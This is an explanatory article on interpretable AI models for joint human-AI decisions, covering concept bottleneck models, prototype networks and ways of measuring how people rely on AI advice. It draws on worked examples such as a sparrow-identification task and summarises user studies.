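# Interpretable models, human concepts and joint human-AI decisions

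## Concepts, explanations and reliance: what the debate is about

An interpretable model is an AI model whose steps from input to answer a person can follow. Researchers build such models mainly for work in which the AI advises and a person makes the final decision, such as reading medical scans or judging loan applications. Machine-learning researchers design models that compute with categories people recognize, and researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction test whether seeing those categories helps people make better decisions.

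*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) compared different forms of AI advice on a small task. British volunteers looked at ten photographs of birds and decided whether each showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Some worked alone. Some received label-only advice, meaning the AI's answer with no explanation. Others saw the answer together with six boxes, each representing a concept. A concept is a property that people have a name for and that the model detects as a step toward its prediction. A box was blue if the model had detected the concept and gray if it had not. Warm-colored eyebrow, warm-colored chest and plain sides counted toward Le Conte's sparrow; crested head, white throat and striped chest counted toward Savannah. A last group could also click on a box to change it and see whether the AI's answer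 changed. Changing a concept's value so that the model recomputes its answer is called an intervention. The AI was right about eight of the ten birds, and the volunteers were not told which eight.

Help for the same person could take other forms. Some models compare a new photograph with prototypes, which are stored examples or image parts, and can display the closest one, such as a Savannah sparrow from the collection with the matching patch of chest marked. A system can also attach a confidence score to its answer, say 62%. Someone who sees "striped chest" in blue can look at the chest, while someone shown a stored example has to judge how similar the two images are. A score of 62% gives no reason for the answer, only a hint about how much to doubt it.

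### Models interpretable by design, and explanations added afterwards

The boxes in the sparrow task are part of the calculation in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. Models that compare inputs with prototypes are also interpretable by design, since they use the comparison to produce the answer.

Most AI systems have no intermediate step that a person could read, so researchers construct an explanation after the fact. One family of methods deletes or masks the words of a text one at a time and highlights those whose absence changes the output most. Another, best known through LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one on inputs close to a single case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats explanations of language models as simplified and possibly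 imprecise approximations, and distinguishes three qualities they may have. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that took place, plausibility is whether it looks sensible to a reader, and utility is whether it helps the reader do what they set out to do. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a fluent, persuasive explanation may give a reason that played no part in the model's answer.

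The gap matters because people use explanations in place of other checks. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts saw an AI's verdict on a claim and could open the underlying evidence. They opened it less often when the verdict came with an explanation in ordinary language, and went back to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. They turned to the evidence because of how the explanation looked, so one that read well but misstated the model's reasons would presumably not have prompted them to check.

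Interpretability by design removes part of this problem, because the model does use the concept values on the screen to produce its answer. But the person sees each concept as a name, and can check or correct its value only if the name describes the property the model learned to detect. Bogani and colleagues trained their sparrow model on labels from a public bird dataset and then reworded the labels for their volunteers. Changing "solid belly" to "plain sides" is harmless. But "brown crown" became "crested head", which replaces a color with a shape, and a label for the color of the nape became one for the color of the eyebrow. A volunteer who looks for a crest is checking a different property from the one the model learned to detect, and if she then intervenes, she gives the model a value for the wrong property.

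Even careful definitions leave room for disagreement. When two of the researchers separately marked which concepts were present, using the definitions written for the volunteers, they agreed on 90% of the markings for the birds. For a companion task about fraudulent emails, with concepts such as "operational tone", they agreed on 74%. There is also weak evidence that mismatches make decisions worse. Among volunteers who could see the sparrow concepts but not change them, each wrongly detected concept was associated with lower odds of a correct final answer on birds the AI had classified correctly (an odds ratio of 0.72). That estimate alone is compatible with no effect. Only the contrast with volunteers who could edit the concepts was statistically significant, and the analysis was exploratory.

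A highlighted word or image region can also mislead, but it depends less on shared vocabulary because it marks something without naming it. Prototypes instead require the person to see the resemblance that the model computed.

### What it means to rely on an AI

Overreliance is following wrong AI advice, as when the volunteer calls a Savannah sparrow a Le Conte's because the AI did. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when she keeps her own answer of "Le Conte's" although the AI correctly said "Savannah". There is a trade-off between the two errors, since a person can avoid all underreliance by always following the advice, or all overreliance by always ignoring it.

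To measure both, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. They then computed two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the final decision is right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the final decision is right.

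Suppose a volunteer classifies 100 sparrows in this way. She is right on 70 by herself, and the AI is right on 80. They give the same answer for 62 birds, and 56 of those answers are correct. They disagree on the other 38, where the AI is right on 24 and the volunteer on 14. If she switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the 24, her RAIR is 50%. If she keeps her own answer on 7 of the 14, her RSR is also 50%. If she changes nothing where the two agreed, she finishes with 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 right answers.

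Her 75 shows augmentation, which means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity requires the person with AI to do better than either the person or the AI alone, so she would have to reach 81 by settling at least 25 of the 38 disagreements correctly. Some authors call this synergy, as *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out. The paper also stresses that the standard is relative. A person who is right on 40 birds in 100 and a model that is right on 45 achieve complementarity if together they get 50, the score expected from tossing a coin. Augmentation is also relative, and a team can achieve it while doing worse than the AI alone. Whether complementarity is possible depends on how the person's errors and the model's errors overlap.

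### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers have often drawn conclusions about reliance from measurements of something else, such as trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They describe trust as an attitude, usually recorded with a questionnaire, and reliance as the behavior of adopting advice or not. For reliance to be appropriate, the person has to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

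Agreement with the AI measures only behavior. It is usually the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The volunteer above agrees with the AI on 81 birds: the original 62, the 12 where she rightly switched and the 7 where she wrongly did. If she switched just as often but chose better, moving to the AI's answer in 19 of the 24 cases where it is right and in none of the 14 where it is wrong, agreement would still be 81% and she would have 89 right answers. If she chose badly, switching in 5 of the 24 and all 14 of the others, agreement would again be 81%, but she would have 61 right answers.

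Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, was the most common measure in the review, reported by 16 of the 22 experiments. Most users of such systems ultimately care about accuracy, but it does not show how the person used the AI's advice. The volunteer's 75 right answers could come from someone who resists all wrong advice but accepts only 5 of the 24 useful corrections, or from someone who accepts 19 of the 24 but also follows all 14 pieces of wrong advice. The first person needs a reason to listen to the AI, but the same reason would not stop the second from accepting wrong advice.

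Measures called "reliance" also differ. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and show how rival approaches classify them. What they call the traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway.

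| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Effect on RAIR or RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Lowers RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises RSR |
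| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The choice changes the numbers a lot. In the original example, the AI is wrong on 20 birds and the volunteer ends with its wrong answer on 13 of them, so her overreliance is 65% on the traditional view. Counting only the birds she had right at first gives 7 of 14, or 50%. The formula in the review's appendix divides the same 7 by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%. Comparing overreliance rates from different experiments therefore means little until the reader has checked what each rate divides by.

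The experiment that introduced RAIR and RSR shows that a trust questionnaire can miss changes in how people rely on advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. About half also saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in the AI's answer. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9% with highlighting, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly changed. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who trusted the AI more took more of its good advice (higher RAIR) but also more of its bad advice (lower RSR), so a design that raises trust does not necessarily improve people's judgment.

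People can also rely heavily on a system they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who rated teaching staff as more competent than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. The students turned to the AI because it was private and always available. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they reveal a reason for relying on AI that explaining its answers would not affect.

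Studies need to report both RAIR and RSR, because a change that raises one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations listing important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. Both estimates had wide margins of error. A single combined score can hide this kind of imbalance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

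A drawback of the two measures is that they require people to answer alone first. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it, and that this may have kept RAIR low in their own experiment. In many workplaces, though, people see the advice from the start. Bogani and colleagues ran the sparrow task that way, so their data can show whether people were right when the AI was wrong, but not whether the AI changed their minds.

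The debate is about five proposals for helping a person and an AI make more correct decisions together. One is to build models that reason with named concepts people already use, so that a person can find the faulty step and correct it. A second is to explain a decision by showing a similar past case, which advocates favor because they think people can recognize similarities they couldn't put into words. A third is to teach people the model's most useful concepts, which may be ones they lack. A fourth, deferral, is to divide the decisions, with a rule for when the model hands a case to a person instead of answering it. The fifth is to change how advice is given, for instance by asking for the person's own answer first or by showing advice only when it is likely to help.

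## The case for models that compute with named human concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue for named concepts in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with help from an AI. She may want to know whether the model gave a high grade because it detected a narrow space between the bones. She may also notice that a "bone spur" it detected is only a flaw in the image, and want to see the grade without it. A standard neural network goes straight from pixels to grade, so it has no value for "bone spur" that she could read or change. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) does have one, which lets her check it, correct it and try out alternatives in terms she already uses at work.

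Koh and colleagues see most promise in fields where professionals already use named concepts to define the answer. Radiologists grade arthritis by looking at bone spurs and joint space, so they know how to check a model that detects the same signs. Concepts can also be easier to judge than the answer. For example, many people who can't name a bird's species can see the color of its wings.

CBMs also help developers locate faults. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, gives the example of a model that misclassifies a living room as a bedroom. If the model detected a bed where there is none, the fault lies in how it detects concepts. If it detected every concept correctly, the fault lies in how it combines them, and developers can repair that part alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa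 Zarlenga, 2026) adds that people can intervene to supply information as well as to correct errors. For example, a radiologist who already knows about a bone spur can enter it as a hint before the model processes the X-ray, which she could hardly do by editing pixels.

Researchers can look for concepts inside an ordinary model instead of building a special one. Koh and colleagues tried this by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read bird attributes from the internal values of a standard network. The probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for the CBMs. Even an accurate probe wouldn't let people edit a concept, because nobody knows how to alter the network's internal values so that one concept changes and nothing else does. If a network outputs concepts alongside its answer, editing them doesn't change the answer either, because the answer isn't computed from them.

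An intervention that asks a "what if" question shows how the model's answer would change, not what would happen to the patient. For example, swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it, and a model could still use swelling to predict the grade. Setting "swelling" to zero would then lower the predicted grade, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not improve the joint.

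### From photograph to concepts to species

A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes the input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces one number for each of k concepts. The label predictor, f, takes those k numbers and produces the answer, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Because f never receives the input itself, it can use only the k concept values, which form the bottleneck. The encoder is usually an opaque deep neural network, so a person can see that it detected a striped chest but not how it did so.

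The table illustrates the calculation with the six concepts of the sparrow task, using invented numbers. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, but g has failed to detect the stripes. Each concept value is a probability, which f multiplies by a fixed weight. Positive weights count toward Savannah and negative ones toward Le Conte's.

| Concept | Weight | Value from g | Contribution | Contribution after intervention |
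|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-colored eyebrow | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Warm-colored chest | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Plain sides | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Crested head | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| White throat | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Striped chest | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.2** | **+1.5** |

The total of −1.2 is below zero, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts this total to a 23% probability of Savannah. A volunteer who sees the stripes sets "striped chest" to 1, which she can do without knowing what a Savannah sparrow looks like. Its contribution rises from 0.3 to 3.0, the total becomes +1.5, and the probability of Savannah rises to 82%.

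A corrected answer doesn't prove that the intervention was correct. If she had overlooked the stripes and wrongly set the eyebrow to 0, the total would have risen to +0.6, and the model would again have output "Savannah".

Developers can also change the weights. *Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that an intervention corrects a single case, whereas editing the model changes how it handles every case. If birders objected that plenty of Savannah sparrows have a yellowish eyebrow, a developer could halve the weight on that concept. This bird's total would rise only to −0.3, still below zero, so the model would still misclassify it, but the edit would also apply to every later photograph.

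### Training, and the results of 2020

To train a CBM in the original way, developers need examples labeled with both the concepts and the right answer. The concept loss measures how far g's outputs are from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. In use, however, f receives the imperfect values that g produces, which differ from those it was trained on. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training g first and then fitting f to its outputs. If g often misses stripes, f can learn to give less weight to a low value for "striped chest". But when a person corrects a value, f receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Joint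 training minimizes a weighted sum, task loss + λ × concept loss, where λ sets the weight of the concept loss. With a small λ, g can shift its concept values toward whatever helps predict the answer. That tends to improve accuracy but risks leakage, where a concept value carries information its name doesn't cover.

The 2020 experiments used two datasets. One has 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The other, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes for the birds, such as wing color and beak shape.

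| Model | X-rays: typical error in grade (root mean square) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| CBM, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| CBM, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Earlier concept-based models had performed worse than ordinary neural networks, but on the X-rays the new ones did at least as well. This countered a common belief that using named concepts must make a model less accurate. On the birds, the new models were still less accurate than ordinary networks, by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by between six and seven with the other two methods.

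The CBMs could also learn from less data. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model performed about as well as the standard network did with all of them. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the training set is very large. There, the avoidable error of an independently trained CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

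((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the amounts of noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers, the bound is 0.1, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's avoidable error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about 0.5. Concepts help most, on this analysis, when they are few and reliable.

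The interventions attracted more attention than the accuracy figures. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of related attributes. A program made these corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the true values from the dataset, which simulates an expert who never errs. Koh and colleagues see the X-ray result as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

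The bird result also calls for caution, because each correction gave the model information derived from the right answer, which a person looking at a single bird doesn't have. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled all crows as having black wings. The program therefore supplied the typical value for the correct species as the "true" value, though it skipped body parts that weren't visible. Koh and colleagues themselves call these results optimistic.

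How well corrections worked depended on how the model was trained. Independent models were slightly less accurate at first but the most accurate once the program had corrected every concept. In one joint model for the X-rays, with λ set very low, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse, because the model's values had drifted from what the concept names meant. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple linear layer than when it was a small neural network, which is a drawback because a linear f is easier to interpret. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

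A final experiment tested whether concepts keep a model from relying on the wrong cues. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint CBM 48%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images showed each attribute against many backgrounds, which made the CBM less likely to associate the two. The advantage depends on the chosen concepts, and 48% is still a high error rate.

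### Later designs

The original design has two practical weaknesses. The named concepts may not hold all the information the task needs (concept incompleteness), and someone has to label the training images accurately with every concept. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate errors in these labels reduce accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of interventions.

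The simplest remedy for missing concepts is a side channel, which gives f extra, unnamed numbers computed from the image to use along with the concepts. This can restore accuracy but weakens interventions. Suppose the extra numbers in the sparrow model also reflect how the chest looks. When the volunteer sets "striped chest" to 1, those numbers still contain the encoder's original mistake, and f may weight them heavily enough to keep the answer at "Le Conte's". She also can't see or edit them.

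Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts instead. For each concept, their model computes two vectors (lists of numbers), one for "present" and one for "absent". It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes f the sum of p times the "present" vector and (1 − p) times the "absent" vector. If p is 0.1, f receives mostly the "absent" vector, but a person who sees that the concept is present can set p to 1, so that f receives only the "present" vector. The training program makes such corrections at random, so f learns to use them. In the paper's experiments, these models matched or beat the accuracy of standard networks and gained more from simulated corrections than ordinary CBMs did.

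The separate vector for "absent" also helps with an ambiguity in ordinary CBMs. Knab and colleagues note that a value of zero in these models can mean weak evidence for a concept, evidence against it, or no information at all. But embeddings make the calculation harder to follow. The reader sees one probability per concept, while f works with whole vectors, so the reader can no longer multiply a displayed value by a weight to get its contribution, as they could in the sparrow table.

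Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) avoided the labeling in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* by having AI models supply the concepts. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for the features that best identify each class, the things often seen near it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or rarely visible in the training images. CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, rated every training image for every remaining phrase. They used these ratings to train a concept layer on top of an existing network, and dropped any concept whose values tracked the ratings poorly. Finally, they fitted a linear f in which most weights are zero.

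This let CBMs work with far larger image datasets. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, the label-free model was right 72% of the time, against 76% for the ordinary network. It used 4,505 concepts, but each class depended on only 25 to 35 of them. On the bird images, it was right 74% of the time without using the dataset's attribute labels, against 77% for the ordinary network.

Interventions on such a model are harder because its concept values aren't probabilities. To tell the model that a bird's chest is striped, a person has to choose a number on a scale with no fixed maximum. Koh and colleagues had the same problem with their bird models, and chose a value near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. The concept names are also less certain, since no person has confirmed that the value labeled "striped chest" is higher for birds with striped chests.

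Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* that concepts written by language models often don't match what is visible in the images, and that many are redundant. Their method shows the language model sample photographs and merges concepts that respond to the same images. It was more accurate than an opaque classifier built on the same image features on all 11 datasets they tested, including ImageNet (74.0% against 72.6%) and the birds (70.1% against 67.4%). So the bottleneck need not make a model less accurate than that classifier, but the classifier is a modest baseline. It uses fixed, general-purpose features, and the standard network that Koh and colleagues trained on the birds had already reached 82.5% in 2020.

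Another approach starts from the model's own categories. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's internal description of an image into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. A multimodal language model then looks at the images that activate a component most strongly and describes what they have in common. This ensures that CLIP can detect the concept, but the name is a guess at what CLIP has detected.

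Knab and colleagues counted two papers on CBMs from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers they surveyed deal only with images. Recent designs increasingly use CLIP and language models to supply concepts, and a linear f is by far the most common choice. None of the three training methods has become standard. The survey also reports that user tests remain scarce and often check whether the concept names make sense to people, but not whether people can use them to make decisions.

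### Choosing what to ask a person

Someone checking 112 attributes for every photograph would save little effort by using the model. Bogani and colleagues kept their sparrow model to six concepts partly for this reason. With a longer list, the system needs a way to choose which concepts a person should check. In 2020 Koh and colleagues used a fixed order, worked out in advance, for the X-rays and a random order for the birds, so many of the bird corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph.

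An obvious rule is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. In the sparrow example that is "plain sides", at 0.3. The volunteer confirms that the sides aren't plain, the total moves from −1.2 to −0.9, and the answer remains wrong. The rule ranks "striped chest", the concept the model missed, joint last because the model gave it a probability of 0.1, which is far from 0.5.

A better rule also accounts for how much the answer would change. If a concept has probability p and weight w, the expected size of the change from learning its true value is 2p(1 − p)|w|. That comes to 0.64 for "warm-colored chest", 0.54 for "striped chest" and 0.42 for "plain sides". Asking about the top two would correct the answer. The chest isn't warm-colored, which brings the total to −0.8, and it is striped, which brings it to +1.9. But the rule still depends on the model's own probabilities.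 If g had given "striped chest" a probability of 0.01, the expected change would have been 0.06, and the system would have asked about it last.

Other methods in the survey by Knab and colleagues reduce the number of corrections a person has to make. Some update related concepts when someone corrects one, so they don't have to correct them all. Another stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar cases.

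People also make mistakes, and most work on interventions ignores this. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) designed a CBM that accounts for these mistakes. For each concept, the model can answer "present" or "absent", or hand the question to a person. It can also hand over the final answer. During training, each wrong answer from the model adds a penalty of 1. Handing over a question adds a fixed penalty q, plus 1 if the person gets it wrong. The best policy is then to ask a person only when their chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than q. Suppose q is 0.1 and the model has a 70% chance of being right about the stripes. It should ask a person who would be right 85% of the time, but not one who would be right 75% of the time.

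To learn this policy, the system needs records of both the person's answers and the correct answers. Computers can't minimize the loss directly because its value jumps instead of changing smoothly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute. They prove that minimizing the substitute also minimizes the original loss, provided that g and f learn independently and the predictors for different concepts share no trainable parameters.

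They tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using recorded answers from people for the final labels. They simulated the answers about concepts, which were always right. The 16 concepts were too few for the task and couldn't separate deer from cats, for example. With no penalty for asking a person (q = 0), the deferring CBM was right 98.4% of the time and handed over about 18% of the final answers. Its accuracy fell to 91.9% when it could hand over only final answers, and to 90.7% when it could hand over only concepts. An opaque model that could hand over final answers reached 94.7%. With a high penalty for asking (q = 0.5), the deferring CBM dropped to 82.9%, below the opaque model's 87.8%. A person can therefore make up for missing concepts, but only if the penalty for asking is low enough.

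The result was less favorable on the bird dataset. The simulated person was always right about the species but sometimes wrong about the attributes, at rates based on how unsure the dataset's annotators had been. Letting the system ask about attributes was no better than letting it ask only about the species. This weakens the argument that concepts are easier for people to judge than the final label. The CBMs of 2020 already predicted about 97% of the bird attributes correctly, so a person must be very accurate to improve on their predictions.

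Questions about attributes can still help in individual cases. In one photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow, grass partly covered the underparts, the shape of the bill was unclear and the back was barely visible. The system queried five of the 112 attributes, and the simulated answers corrected its identification. The person can also see from those five attributes where the model is likely to be weak, which a single confidence score for the species would not show.

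*DeCoDe* (2025) adds a third option, combining the person's judgment with the system's, and uses the concepts to choose among the options. The method of Pugnana and colleagues assumes a single expert and treats the concepts as unrelated. It also penalizes asking a person about the shape of a bird's bill as much as handing over the whole identification, although the question should take less effort.

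## The case for explaining by example, and whether people see the likeness

A concept bottleneck model can show people only properties that someone has named, but people often classify by resemblance, and some resemblances have no name. A volunteer in the sparrow task may see that the yellowish tone of a bird's face matches one photograph better than another, even if she has no word for the difference. A prototype lets her judge the match by eye. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that experts already work this way. Radiologists compare a suspected tumor with typical images of tumors, and a birdwatcher might explain that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a clay-colored sparrow.

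Prototypes also save developers the work of listing and labeling concepts. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* that few datasets have concept labels. Developers also may not know in advance which concepts will matter. A prototype model can learn which parts to compare when the only labels are the final answers, such as the species of each bird.

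Some of those parts reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on these models, gives the example of a skin-lesion classifier. One of its prototypes showed colored patches that appeared in the photographs only beside benign lesions. A doctor who saw this prototype would know that the model was using an irrelevant cue. A list of medical concepts would be very unlikely to include "colored patch".

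The doctor can spot that fault just by looking at the prototype, but to judge a single answer she also has to see how the prototype resembles the new image. The model computes this likeness as a distance between two lists of numbers.

### How ProtoPNet turns resemblance into an answer

Chen and colleagues named their model ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. A standard image network first converts a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each a list of at least 128 numbers describing one region. A prototype is a list of the same length, and ProtoPNet has ten for each of the 200 species in the CUB bird dataset, or 2,000 in all.

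The model measures the distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 patches, and converts it to a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the patch and the prototype are identical. The score is high when they are close and falls toward zero as the distance between them grows. For each prototype, the model keeps only the score of the best-matching patch. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is small enough to ignore, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

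The model then multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392 against two of that species' prototypes. A user can compare each part with its prototype and see how much the match added to the total.

The network and the prototypes learn together. Training minimizes

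classification loss + λ₁ × cluster loss + λ₂ × separation loss,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two added terms. To compute the cluster loss, the training program takes each photograph, finds the patch closest to any prototype of the bird's own species, and averages these squared distances over all photographs. Lowering this loss gives every Savannah sparrow at least one patch that lies close to a Savannah prototype. The separation loss uses the closest prototype from any other species and has a minus sign in front, so lowering it pushes the patches of a Savannah sparrow away from Le Conte's prototypes.

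At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture to show a user. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of the same species. They prove that this leaves a correct prediction unchanged under certain conditions, mainly that the prototypes move only a little and that the scores of the top two species are far enough apart. A last round of training adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing the weights between each prototype and other species toward zero. Otherwise the model could classify a bird as a Savannah sparrow largely because it doesn't look like a Le Conte's.

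Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and tested them on cropped bird photographs. The effect on accuracy was small, ranging from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9, depending on the network. Three ProtoPNets combined were right 84.8% of the time, though a user would have three times as many prototypes to look at.

However, none of the three losses measures whether people see two patches as alike. The losses depend only on the species labels, so the network can place two patches close together for any reason that helps it separate the species, such as a texture that people overlook or the sky behind the bird. The display is also somewhat imprecise. ProtoPNet marks each match with a rectangle, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues point out that the numbers for a patch are computed from a much larger area of the photograph.

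### A tree with fewer comparisons

Nobody can check 2,000 comparisons for one bird. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, called ProtoTree, which works like the game "Guess Who?". At each branch, the model checks the photograph for one prototype and goes right if it finds it and left if it doesn't. One bird had a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye, so the model identified it as a scarlet tanager.

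The probability of taking the right-hand branch is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch. A distance of 0.1 gives 90%, and a distance of 0.7 gives 50%. During training, the model follows both branches at every point and multiplies the probabilities along each path to weight the answer at its end. In use, it can follow just the most probable path, which gave the same answer as following every path for 99.9% of the test photographs.

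After pruning, the tree needed about 200 prototypes for the 200 species, and it compared a typical bird with about eight of them. It was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a single ProtoPNet. The tree had an advantage in this comparison because Nauta and colleagues started from a larger network already trained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet started from one trained on general images.

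The shorter explanation can be harder to understand. A prototype near the top of the tree has to divide all the species into two groups, so it often shows nothing that a person would connect with the bird being identified. Some prototypes show background, such as the green leaf one tree used to tell gray catbirds from black terns, because the training photographs usually showed terns against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the tree makes the bias visible. They also acknowledge that people's sense of similarity could differ from the model's, and that it wasn't always clear why the model had matched an image with a prototype.

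### Do people see the likeness?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. It tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with GradCAM and BagNet, which highlight image regions with a heatmap. In one task, participants saw a photograph, the model's prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions and picked the prediction they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations and not their own knowledge of birds.

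Across the four methods, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction out of four, they succeeded only about 40% of the time, against 25% by guessing. The results for birds differed a lot between methods:

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct prediction picked from four, when the model was right |
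|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet did better here than the overall figures suggest. Participants believed its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, the widest gap of the four methods. With ProtoTree the gap was only three points. Participants did understand how a decision tree works, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. The last column is probably too favorable to all four methods. When the model was wrong and the correct species was among the options, success fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues didn't run that test for the prototype models.

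Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. Their experiment can't fully support this, because no group judged the predictions without an explanation. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, since the species names were hidden. The results do show that people often failed to recognize a mistake when they were given an explanation.

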